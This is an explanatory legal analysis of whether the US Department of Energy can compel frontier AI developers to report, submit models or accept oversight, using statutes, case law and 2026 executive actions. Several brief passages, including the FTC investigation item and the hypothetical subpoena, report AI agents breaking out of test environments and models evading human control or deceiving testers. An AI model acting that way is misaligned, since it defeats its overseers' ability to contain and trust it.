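# Limits of Department of Energy legal authority over private frontier AI developers

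## The Energy Department, AI developers and the meaning of a legal requirement

The US Department of Energy maintains the country's nuclear weapons, funds a large share of its research in the physical sciences and carries out much of federal energy policy. It owns some of the fastest computers in the world, and its staff have long experience keeping secrets, so people who want the federal government to test or guard the most capable AI models often propose that the department do it. Most of those models belong to private companies called frontier AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Even if the department would be very good at the job, it may be unable to make a company cooperate. Its power to do so depends on particular statutes, most of which Congress wrote with nuclear material, electricity or military supply in mind.

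### The department and its laboratories

The Secretary of Energy, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, heads the department. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) carries out its nuclear weapons work and also works against nuclear proliferation. NNSA is semi-autonomous in that, under the statute that created it, its employees take direction from the Secretary and NNSA's own Administrator but not from other department officials.

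Most of the technical talent works in 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, are NNSA's weapons laboratories. The government owns the laboratories, but companies, universities and non-profit groups run all but one of them under contract. Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, a 2024 essay, put the laboratories' contractor workforce at more than 95,000, with about 14,000 federal officials supervising. So most of the people who could examine an AI model and determine what it can do are not government officers and have no authority to command anyone outside their own laboratory.

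Poneman was deputy secretary of energy from 2009 to 2014, and his essay is a useful statement of the case for the department. The department descends from the Manhattan Project, through the Atomic Energy Commission and a short-lived research agency of the 1970s, and it kept the habits of secrecy from its bomb work. When he wrote, its laboratories had three of the world's fastest supercomputers. It also has experience serving commercial rivals at the same time. Idaho National Laboratory helps competing designers of nuclear reactors, using separate teams of scientists and strict confidentiality to protect each firm's secrets from the others. AI also needs enormous amounts of electricity, and energy is the department's field.

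Poneman said the Manhattan Project is a poor model for AI because private companies already hold the people, the intellectual property and the money. He thought no other executive branch agency had deeper technical competence than the Energy Department, but he did not argue that it could already set rules for those companies. Instead, he asked for "comprehensive legislation" on the deployment, use and export of AI, along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which still governs nuclear energy.

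The department's main AI programme today, the Genesis Mission, is a partnership with industry. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a web page since updated, describes the mission as joining the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools into one system for research. According to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies contributing AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion to its consortium. A company does not accept the department as its regulator by contributing to a research programme.

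### What makes a demand binding

A federal agency has no general authority over private firms. The Supreme Court said in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency has no power to act until Congress gives it some. Congress can give power to the Secretary of Energy in two ways. It can do so directly, in a statute that names the office, or it can give the power to the President, who then assigns it to the Secretary, usually by executive order. A general law, section 301 of title 3 of the US Code, allows the President to make such assignments to officials whom the Senate has confirmed. This delegated power can be no larger than what the President held, and the President can take it back or move it to another department.

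An executive order directs the President's subordinates, but it can impose a duty on a private company only where the Constitution or a statute supplies the power. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in 1952 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, when it held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by order. If a President ordered the Energy Department to secure frontier AI, officials would have to act on the order, but developers would have to do only what a statute already allowed the government to require.

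The department's supercomputers, security clearances and expertise do not give it legal authority over private AI developers either. The department can run a model on its supercomputers if it has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, but owning the computers does not oblige any developer to hand over weights. A security clearance lets a person receive classified information and places duties on that person, but it gives them no authority over a company. Expertise may be the most useful of the three in practice, since a developer may want the laboratories' help in testing its model for knowledge of weapons, and NNSA has tested AI models on this voluntary basis. The developer can also end this help when it likes, subject to any agreement it has signed.

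The force of any statute that might give the department further authority depends on whom it binds, what an official may order, what happens if a company refuses, and what limits the power has. People most often overlook the consequences of refusal. Some statutes impose fines or criminal penalties. Others let an agency issue an administrative subpoena, its own demand for documents or testimony, but a company that refuses usually faces no penalty until a judge has ordered it to comply. A company that refuses a demand under a contract may lose only the contract. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also read statutes with some suspicion when an agency claims a very large new power based on old wording.

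### Six demands a government might make

Proposals for federal oversight of frontier AI tend to use general terms such as "testing", "oversight" or "security". These terms cover legally separate demands, and a statute that supports one demand may not support another.

- Report information. The developer tells the government about its training runs, computing power, test results or security failures. It hands over answers and documents and keeps the model.
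- Hand over a model or its weights. There is a large difference between the two. A developer that offers access through its own interface can watch what testers do and can cut them off. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, copy it and alter it without the developer.
- Admit inspectors to offices, data centers or computer systems, where they may see things the company would not have chosen to report.
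- Meet security standards, for example on vetting staff, guarding buildings and protecting weights from theft. This is a continuing duty, and somebody has to write the standard and check compliance.
- Delay a release, either for a fixed period or until the government has finished its tests. If the developer may not release at all without approval, the government has a licensing power.
- Stop training or use. This demand goes furthest, because it covers a model that the company has never released and runs only for its own staff.

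A subpoena for test results does not give an agency the right to enter a data center. An agency that can set security rules for a building may have no authority over when the company inside launches a product. Much of the disagreement over what the department "could do" about AI comes from confusing these kinds of authority, usually by treating a power to obtain information, which is fairly common in federal law, as a power to stop something, which is rarer.

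### Who holds the federal role now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has the most regular contact with developers of any federal office. It tests AI models under voluntary agreements. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that these built on earlier partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. An interagency group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) conducts the evaluations under CAISI's oversight, focusing on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or say what controls might follow a bad result,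 according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Without the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether testers receive model weights or only access to the model, or how easily a company can withdraw.

In the same month, the White House was considering a much stronger measure, an executive order requiring approval before AI models could be deployed. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, has no such requirement. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had asked for 90 days of early access to models, compared with 30 in the signed text. The Federal Register published the order on June 5 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

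Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals with frontier models. It gives the lead to three officials: the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, and two White House offices. The section does not name the Energy Department, which could take part only under a phrase about coordination with "other agencies, as appropriate".

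The section gave these officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director determines which models qualify, after consulting others. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order chose an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. The order also passed over the weapons laboratories, which might have been a natural choice if the threshold had concerned nuclear or biological knowledge.

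The other task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Officials "shall" design the framework, while developers "would be able to" use it for three purposes: to find out whether a model under development is a covered frontier model, to give the government access to such a model, and to work with the government in choosing "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The access lasts up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to *other* trusted partners. The developer sets the date of that limited release, which may come well before the public one.

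Of the six demands, the framework covers some reporting and some access, both at the developer's option. It mentions access to models but never mentions weights. Its terms on cybersecurity, insider risk and nondisclosure are most naturally read as conditions on how the government handles a model it has received. Section 3 provides for no inspectors, no mandatory security standard for developers, and no way to stop training. Any delay is indirect. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advise developers to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules.

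Section 3 of the June order ends by stating that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This clause applies only to section 3, although Levi and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Skadden, describe it as if it covered the whole order. More important for the Energy Department, the clause does not repeal any statute, and no executive order could. Section 5 also preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". The order therefore neither removed any power the Secretary of Energy may have over AI developers under an older act nor granted a new one, and it cites no particular statute as its basis.

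Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer could not sue on the order alone to enforce the 30-day limit, though it could still resist a demand that no statute authorized.

The order contains no penalty for companies that stay out, though Levi and colleagues think they may do worse in winning government contracts, getting early federal cybersecurity help or being chosen as trusted partners. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* says companies that dislike government review can opt out. The government can also apply public pressure, which may move a large company but is not a legal sanction. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House publicly urged Meta to join the government's voluntary review of models, which it had not yet done.

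### Changes since August 2026

The officials finished the framework at about the 60-day deadline. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and staff met the companies the next day. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present, and that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

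The public has not seen the framework that the companies agreed to. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The White House nevertheless decided to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It had still not published them on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. The framework may give the Energy Department or its laboratories some part in testing, but a voluntary framework could not give the department power to compel developers.

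At the end of September the President held a roundtable with AI executives, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It calls for internal controls to monitor what models can do, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review reports on those controls. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the President called the commitment "morally binding" and that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

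On September 29 the President also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order changes the wording of newer federal documents, including the Energy Department's web pages, but gives no agency new power over developers.

The Super Intelligence Force followed in early October. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, and it answers to the President and the White House chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael and the federal personnel director Scott Kupor. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent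 are also members. Stan found that the Force had no statutory authority and no budget.

Ferguson's role at the FTC carries statutory powers that his role in the Force does not. As FTC chairman, he had begun investigating two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, after AI agents broke out of their test environments. Stan expected formal demands within weeks. The FTC Act allows the commission to demand documents and testimony, and a federal court can order a company to comply. As a leader of the Force, Ferguson can ask the same companies for the same documents, but they are free to decline.

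## What the Department of Energy Organization Act gives the Secretary

Congress created the department in August 1977 through the Department of Energy Organization Act. Several agencies had shared responsibility for energy until then, and after the oil shortages of 1973 and 1974 Congress wanted one department to run energy policy. The Act mostly transferred other agencies' duties to a new Secretary, along with ordinary powers for carrying them out, such as making rules, issuing subpoenas and signing contracts. The Secretary can use these powers only for duties the Secretary already has, though on a quick reading they can seem general enough to use on an AI developer.

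### Purposes, functions and powers

The Act opens with findings and purposes, in sections 7111 and 7112 of title 42 of the US Code. The findings describe dependence on foreign energy as a threat to national security. The purposes include a balanced programme of energy research, competition among energy suppliers and an adequate supply of energy at reasonable cost. These sections explain why Congress set up the department. They place no duties on private firms and carry no penalties. A judge may consult them when a later provision is unclear, but an official who wants to order a company to do something needs legal authority from somewhere else.

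The Act gives the Secretary "functions", which section 7101 defines to include duties, powers, rights and activities. Section 7151, as codified, transferred to the Secretary all the functions of the Federal Energy Administration and the Energy Research and Development Administration. The first had managed fuel supplies and collected energy data after the oil crisis, and the second had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's research and nuclear weapons work. The Secretary also took over the Federal Power Commission's functions, except those given to a new independent electricity and gas regulator, to which the Secretary may send proposals. Other sections transferred responsibility for selling power from federal dams, the Navy's petroleum reserves and an industrial energy conservation programme.

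The transfer did not change the scope of these functions. Section 7251 lets the Secretary use whatever legal authority the previous agency had for a transferred function. No agency supervised the makers of AI models in 1977, so the transfers could not have included that job, and authority for it would have to come from a later statute.

The Secretary also cannot fill this gap by reorganizing the department. Section 7253 allows the Secretary to create and rearrange offices, although NNSA has separate protection from such changes. The Secretary could open an office of AI safety, but its officials would have only the powers over private companies that the Secretary already has.

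### Rules, subpoenas and contracts

Section 7254 of the U.S. Code authorizes the Secretary to issue "procedural and administrative rules and regulations" needed to run the "functions now or hereafter vested in him". Those functions include any that Congress assigns after 1977, but each rule must serve one of them and must be procedural or administrative. The Secretary could use this section to set rules for how companies mark trade secrets in documents they send to the department. Requiring every frontier AI developer to report its training runs would create a new duty for outsiders, so the Secretary would need another statute to do it. For example, the department sets efficiency standards for refrigerators under a separate energy conservation law that tells it to set them.

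The subpoena power in section 7255 is a better prospect for investigating an AI company. It gives the Secretary the FTC's powers under section 49 of title 15 to demand documents and testimony, but only "with respect to all functions vested in, or transferred or delegated to, the Secretary" by "this chapter". A note in the U.S. Code explains that the original Act said "this Act", so the phrase means the Organization Act itself. That is narrower than the rulemaking section, which also covers functions that Congress adds in other laws. If a company refuses a demand, the department, like the FTC, has to go to court, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it then disobeys the judge.

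The leading case on the section is the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Exxon Corporation* (1980), and it favours the department. In 1978 Congress had told the Secretary to study whether large oil companies were subsidizing their own sales of motor fuel, possibly to drive out competitors. The law ordering the study did not mention subpoenas, but the department issued them to nine companies. Six negotiated terms for handing over documents voluntarily, while Exxon, Shell and Marathon resisted the subpoenas.

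The three companies argued that a power copied from the FTC covered only investigations of particular suspects for particular violations, not general studies of an industry. The court disagreed, finding no such distinction in the FTC's statute or in earlier cases. It also held that Congress did not need to mention subpoenas in the 1978 law, because the study was already "well within the range of administrative inquiry" that the Organization Act allowed. A later law could reinforce a function under the Act without taking it outside the words "by this chapter". Judge Wilkey dissented, pointing out that two of the legislators most active on the 1978 law had said flatly that the study would carry no subpoena power.

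The majority cited the purposes in section 7112, but it also relied on provisions that assign work. One gives assistant secretaries responsibility for competition and consumer protection, another sets up an energy data programme, and a third requires an annual report on competitive practices. A study of motor fuel prices fitted all three. The majority's reasoning therefore gives little support to the view that a purpose clause would have been enough by itself.

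Even so, the court's order let the companies keep their most sensitive documents at offices in Washington, where officials would go to read them and could take a copy only if they gave reasons for requesting it. An AI developer could ask for similar terms. The D.C. Circuit also distinguished *United States v. Iannone* (1979), in which it had refused to let the department's Inspector General compel live testimony because Congress had given that official power only over documents.

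The FTC provision is also limited to "documentary evidence", which the FTC Act defines with a list of papers, correspondence and business records. A test report is plainly a document. Model weights are a computer file, but they are closer to a product than to a record, and a developer would have a good argument that section 49 does not cover them. The section would not require a developer to run new tests or to delay a release while officials read the results of old ones.

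Section 7256 authorizes the Secretary to enter into contracts, leases, cooperative agreements and similar transactions with private organizations. It also refers to carrying out functions "now or hereafter vested in the Secretary", and Congress must first appropriate any money spent. The department can use this power to pay for access to a model or to agree on security terms with a supplier. Any agreement requires the company's consent, so the department cannot use this section to bind a developer that refuses.

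### The duty to report energy use

The department has one compulsory power that can reach AI companies, because they use so much electricity. Its statistical agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), can demand answers from them. Section 7135 of the Organization Act established EIA, but its authority to demand answers comes mainly from an older law, the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974. The functions under that law passed to the Secretary in 1977, according to the U.S. Code.

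That Act applies to people who own or operate facilities or business premises and take part in energy supply or "major energy consumption". They must provide the reports and records that officials require by regulation or order, and officials may inspect premises to check the answers. In a March 2026 letter to EIA, published by Senator Warren's office, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley cited the consumption wording as explicit authority to survey data centers. The senators seem to be right, because a building that draws as much power as a small city is a major energy consumer on any ordinary reading.

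A second law from 1974, the Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act, directs the collection of "energy information" needed for energy policy. The term covers the production, distribution and consumption of energy, and related matters such as prices, costs, capital investment and corporate structure. The law's penalty provision, section 797 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, originally allowed a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, since raised for inflation, and a criminal fine of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. The government can also seek an injunction, which matters more to a company spending billions of dollars on computing because the fines are trivial at that scale.

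EIA began with voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area, which it announced on March 25, 2026 (EIA 2026). It identified 196 companies that ran data centers in those places and planned to ask each about energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, server metrics and cooling for at least one site. In its reply to Warren, EIA explained that the pilots used a general clearance from the White House budget office that requires responses to be voluntary.

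EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, told the senators in a letter that the agency planned a mandatory national survey, according to an April release from Senator Warren's office (2026). On November 27 EIA proposed Form EIA-872, an annual survey of every data center with computing equipment designed to draw at least 1 megawatt. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) put the number of respondents at 1,400 and the work at about nine hours each. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and EIA intends to run the survey that year. EIA did not specify in the notice whether answers will be compulsory, as Voltgrid News pointed out, and Abbey's letter is the best evidence that they will be. As of early December 2026, the pilots are voluntary and the national form is only a proposal, so no operator yet has to answer an EIA survey designed for data centers.

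EIA has reason to go slowly. In 2024 it used emergency authority to start a survey of cryptocurrency mines, then stopped after two companies in the industry sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, as Kearney reported for Reuters. The suit concerned the Paperwork Reduction Act, which normally requires an agency to get public comment and budget office approval before it sends out a form. The Act also protects anyone who ignores a form that lacks a valid approval number. EIA kept its underlying power to collect energy data, and it is now following the slower process of comment and approval that it skipped in 2024.

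Congress may change the rules again through the Data Center Oversight Act, a House bill from late October 2026 that would require operators to report ownership, energy and water use to EIA. Fines could reach $1 million a day (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). On December 3, President Trump signed a separate permitting law that includes rules on who pays for grid connections (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs*). That law also makes EIA include computing sites in Form 861, according to a Taiwanese report (商傳媒, 2026, *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*). Electric utilities file that form, so EIA would get more information about data centers without necessarily asking developers anything new.

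EIA can ask how much electricity a site used, where the power came from and how the operator cools the machines. It could probably also ask how much of the electricity went to training AI models and how much to running them for customers, since both are questions about energy consumption. The published topics of the pilots do not include that breakdown. *Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urges Congress to require EIA to collect it.

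Even with the split, EIA would have a figure for energy use, not a description of a model. A data center that draws 100 megawatts for 90 days uses 216 gigawatt-hours, whether its owner is training one large model, training fifty small ones or answering questions from the public. With enough detail about the chips, an analyst might estimate the amount of computing from that figure, but could not tell whether the model helps people make weapons or whether it tried to deceive its testers. Questions about those things have no evident connection to energy policy, and EIA would have trouble describing the answers as "energy information".

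There are practical obstacles too. The form goes to whoever runs the data center, so a developer that rents computing from a cloud company may never receive one. EIA plans to collect the answers under a 2018 law on confidential statistics and publish only totals. That law forbids using identifiable answers for regulation or law enforcement unless the respondent agrees, so other officials in the department could not search the forms for a developer training something alarming and then act against it.

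### A subpoena for safety test results

Suppose the Secretary reads in the news that a developer's unreleased model did badly in internal safety tests, and wants to see the results. The department issues a subpoena under section 7255 for all reports on the model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and to evade human control. The company refuses, and the Justice Department asks a district court to enforce the subpoena.

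The government would do well on much of the case. The developer is a corporation, which section 49 covers, and the test reports are documents. Under *Exxon*, the department could use a subpoena to gather information for a study without accusing the company of breaking a law. The judge would then ask whether the demand is reasonably relevant to a legitimate statutory purpose and not too burdensome, the standard the D.C. Circuit applied to the oil companies. A few hundred pages of test results would be a light burden compared with what the oil companies had to produce.

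Relevance is the difficult requirement, because the government must show the judge that the documents relate to a function that the Organization Act gives the Secretary. The energy data function does not suffice, for the reasons above. The government might instead cite energy research, since the Act transferred a large research programme to the department. It might add that the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs the Secretary to run a research programme on AI, including work on making AI methods more reliable.

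This answer has some force, because *Exxon* allows a later law to reinforce an older function. But both laws describe research that the department is to carry out or fund, and neither tells it to check other people's products. If a research function supported subpoenas for anything useful to the research, the Secretary could demand the laboratory notebooks of every battery company and chip designer in the country. In *Exxon*, Congress had ordered a study of named practices in a named industry, and the department could not complete that study without the companies' records. No comparable instruction covers the safety of commercial AI models. The court would most likely refuse to enforce the subpoena, and the developer would then face no penalty for having resisted it.

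If the same officials asked the same company for a year of electricity records from its largest data center, they could cite the energy data provisions and would probably win.

### The nuclear security argument

The government's best chance is to rely on the department's nuclear work. The weapons programme came to the Secretary in 1977 from the Energy Research and Development Administration, so it is literally a function transferred "by this chapter". Section 2401 of title 50, which Congress enacted later, gives NNSA missions that include promoting nonproliferation and reducing the global danger from weapons of mass destruction. A model that could guide someone through the design of a nuclear weapon would bear directly on those missions. A lawyer for the department would therefore narrow the subpoena to tests of nuclear weapons knowledge, describe it as part of a study of proliferation risks,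 and cite *Exxon* for the rest of the argument.

A court would have to take this version seriously because the department has unmatched expertise and long-standing responsibility in the subject, and judges are usually reluctant to second-guess the government on nuclear weapons. The definition of "function" also supports this version, since it covers activities as well as formal powers, and the department's staff study how others might acquire a bomb.

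The argument is again weakest where it moves from the department's own work to a demand on outsiders. The functions transferred in 1977 were mainly to design, build and maintain American weapons and to run the laboratories that did so. NNSA's broader missions are in a different statute and, like the purpose clause in section 7112, describe goals for the agency and impose nothing on companies. Under *Exxon*, the department could use a later statute to reinforce a function it already had under the Organization Act, but the government would still need to show that the old weapons functions included investigating private firms whose products might spread dangerous knowledge. A judge today would also give the department's own reading less weight than a judge in 1980 might have. The question is open, and a narrow nuclear subpoena might survive even though the general one would fail.

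If the department won, it would receive only the developer's existing documents on nuclear weapons tests, probably under a protective order. Its argument is weaker for biological weapons, where it could cite the general mission on weapons of mass destruction but not the transferred weapons programme, and gives little support on cyberattacks or loss of human control. If the documents revealed a serious danger, the department would need a different statute to act on it.

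## Nuclear licensing and inspection, and why they stop at nuclear facilities

Nuclear law gives the federal government powers over private companies that the Organization Act does not. A company needs government approval to run a commercial reactor, and officials can inspect the reactor while it operates and shut it down. Most of these powers belong to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which is separate from the department. The department regulates its own nuclear sites, the contractors who work there and a small but growing number of private reactors.

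### What a nuclear license requires

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear energy to private companies under a licensing system. Section 2131 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful for anyone in the country to make, possess or use a "utilization or production facility" without a license. A utilization facility is usually a reactor. A production facility makes or separates special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Other sections of the Act control the materials. Wilfully running an unlicensed reactor is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

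Applicants for a commercial license must agree to follow safety standards and to provide any technical information the regulator considers necessary for security and public safety. A license lasts up to 40 years and can be renewed. The regulator must refuse a license if it believes the license would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2201, the regulator can also set rules for the design, location and operation of a facility, require records and inspect licensed activities. A law that gave a regulator the same powers over AI models would provide a legal basis for most demands a government might make of a developer, including demands to delay a release or stop training.

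### How Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission

The 1954 Act gave all this authority to the Atomic Energy Commission, which also built weapons, funded reactor research and promoted nuclear power. Critics thought these other jobs would make it a poor judge of reactor safety. In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress abolished the commission and divided its work. The NRC took over licensing and related regulation. The Energy Research and Development Administration, the department's predecessor, took over the rest, including the weapons programme.

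The Atomic Energy Act still refers to "the Commission" in most places, so readers have to work out which successor agency holds a given power. The department kept the general powers in section 2201 for the functions it inherited. These include the power to subpoena "any person", licensed or not, in support of any authority in the Act. The department could use it to subpoena an AI developer whose documents bore on one of its nuclear functions, such as protecting Restricted Data (the nuclear information the Act controls), but not to conduct a general inquiry into AI safety.

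The division holds even where the department helps pay for a reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) lists up to $1.6 billion in department funding, half the cost, for TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. TerraPower still needed a construction permit from the NRC, which approved it in March 2026.

The department does not need an NRC license for most of its own facilities. Section 2140 of the U.S. Code exempts facilities built or operated "under contract with and for the account of the Commission", which here means the department. Under exceptions in section 202 of the 1974 Act, as codified, the NRC does license the department's demonstration reactors if they are part of an electric utility's generating system, or if their purpose is to show that a design is suitable for commercial use.

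### Safety enforcement against contractors

Companies and universities run nearly all the laboratories, so the department needs a way to discipline them. Its nuclear safety rules require the operator of a nuclear facility to analyse what could go wrong and maintain the controls that prevent it. Other rules limit radiation doses and set standards for ordinary workplace safety. Department staff inspect the sites, investigate accidents and issue notices of violation.

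Three sections of the Atomic Energy Act provide for fines. Section 234A covers nuclear safety and applies to contractors whom the government has promised to cover against nuclear accident claims, and to their subcontractors and suppliers. The original maximum was $100,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. Section 234C covers worker health and safety, with a lower maximum. Section 234B covers contractors who break the department's rules on protecting classified or sensitive information. Congress has since provided for inflation increases, but the fines remain small compared with a frontier AI developer's budget.

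An AI developer could come under these rules by working for the department. For example, a laboratory might hire one to install servers in a building where staff handle plutonium. If the developer's engineers ignored electrical safety rules or entered a radiation area without authorization, the department could investigate and might fine the company. The department could also fine a developer that received classified data under a contract and stored it carelessly. If the developer had trained a model on that data, the duty to protect the data could extend to the model's weights.

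A developer that only rents department land for a commercial data center would probably be outside the department's worker safety rules, although its lease could impose similar terms. The rules define a contractor as a company with responsibility for work at a department site that furthers a department mission, and training a commercial chatbot does not obviously further one. Even a developer that counted as a contractor would be responsible under the department's rules for injuries, radiation and mishandled information, but not for whether its model is safe to release.

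### Private reactors under department authority

For decades the department used its exemption from licensing mainly for research reactors. President Trump tried to use the exemption much more widely through four executive orders on nuclear energy, signed on May 23, 2025. *Testimony of Dr. John C. Wagner* (Wagner, 2026), given to a Senate committee by the director of Idaho National Laboratory, describes the orders. One of them, Executive Order 14301, found that non-commercial advanced reactors under the department's control serve research and therefore fall within its jurisdiction. It also created a pilot programme for privately developed reactors, with the goal of starting a sustained chain reaction in at least three of them by July 4, 2026.

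A company in the program makes an agreement with the department and submits a safety analysis for its approval, instead of applying to the NRC. The department can refuse to let the reactor start and can enforce its safety requirements afterwards. The department has this power because the company wants to run a reactor and would otherwise need an NRC license.

Nuclear News' *DOE, INL, Kairos talk nuclear energy at Senate committee hearing* (2026) reported that the programme had 11 reactors in March 2026, when some observers doubted that three would be ready in time. The programme beat its target, and the Department of Energy (2026) announced a fourth chain reaction ahead of the deadline, at zero power in Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X. A fifth followed in August at Oklo's test reactor in Lockhart, Texas. Patel's *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (2026) reported that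 it was the first on private land. The department is therefore already using this authority away from federal sites.

In August, the department's reactor innovation center chose 13 more projects, from 12 companies, for a follow-on program, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad (Patel (2026), *NRIC Adds 13 Projects to Nuclear Energy Launch Pad*). On October 22, the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies use data from department and military reactors in their applications for commercial licenses (Patel (2026), *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). A company can therefore test a reactor under the department and then submit the results to the NRC.

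The legal basis for these changes is less settled than their pace suggests. *Officials defend expanded roles for DOE, Pentagon in licensing reactors* (Camacho, 2025) quotes critics who said that the shift defied Congress's intentions in creating the NRC and could politicize safety reviews. Critics can point to the text of section 202, because a company that builds a first reactor nearly always hopes to sell more. Wagner, who supports the programme, conceded to the senators that one could reasonably describe almost any private demonstration project as a step towards commercial use, and he asked Congress to delete or narrow the exception. The President's finding that the reactors are for research may help the department in court, but an executive order cannot amend section 202.

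The law firm Orrick explains in *Beyond the NRC* (2026) that a department-authorized reactor may generate power only as an incidental result of its main purpose. The department can sell that power, but it is unclear whether a private partner may sell it on the government's behalf, or when sales become large enough to involve the NRC. Selling power to AI data centers on federal land also appeared to Wagner to require an NRC license.

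### The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Deployment Act

Senators Mike Lee and Dave McCormick introduced a bill on April 14, 2026, that would settle most of these questions in the department's favour. The *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Deployment Act of 2026* (S. 4284; U.S. Senate, 2026) would remove both of section 202's exceptions for demonstration reactors. It would also change the licensing exemption to cover facilities under contract with the department "at any location", including those sponsored by a private company.

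The larger change is that the department could authorize and regulate commercial reactors and fuel plants on federal land, or anywhere if they served "Federal purposes". The bill does not define that phrase but gives selling electricity to a federal power marketing agency as an example. These agencies, such as the Bonneville Power Administration, mostly sell power from federal dams. One could buy a private reactor's output and resell it, so the exemption might cover a good deal of ordinary power generation.

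S. 4284 would also write the Launch Pad into law and require its companies to pay the full cost of building, running and dismantling their plants. The NRC would have a year to remove the limits its regulations place on the department's authority outside federal sites. Nuclear News' *Senate bill looks to clarify DOE authority over advanced reactors* (2026) reported that five reactor companies, including Oklo and Aalo, endorsed the bill. Lee chairs the committee that received it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

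The bill limits the new commercial authority to facilities "involving source material, byproduct material, or special nuclear material". The department would gain the power to license some private companies' nuclear plants, but the bill places no conditions on customers who use the electricity, such as AI developers.

### A data center beside an authorized reactor

Suppose a frontier AI developer builds a data center at Idaho National Laboratory and buys its electricity from a small reactor next door, which another company owns. Congress has passed S. 4284, so the department's authority over the reactor is secure. Its inspectors could examine:

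- the fuel, including the quantity on site, how the company stores it and who can reach it
- the reactor's design, maintenance records, control room and operator training
- radiation doses, waste and spent fuel
- emergency plans, which would have to provide for evacuating the data center
- hazards that the data center creates for the reactor, such as a battery fire or a sudden drop in electricity demand when thousands of servers shut down
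- any software connected to the reactor's controls.

The last item could give the department authority over an AI model. Wagner described a project, PROMETHEUS, in which AI systems are to design and operate a reactor with minimal human intervention. If the developer's model ran the reactor, the department could demand proof that it did so safely, and could forbid the company to use it for that purpose.

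A nuclear inspector's authority over a plant does not extend to the AI models being trained on servers next to the plant. The developer could refuse a request for the results of a model's cyberattack tests, because those results have no bearing on fuel, radiation or the safe operation of the plant.

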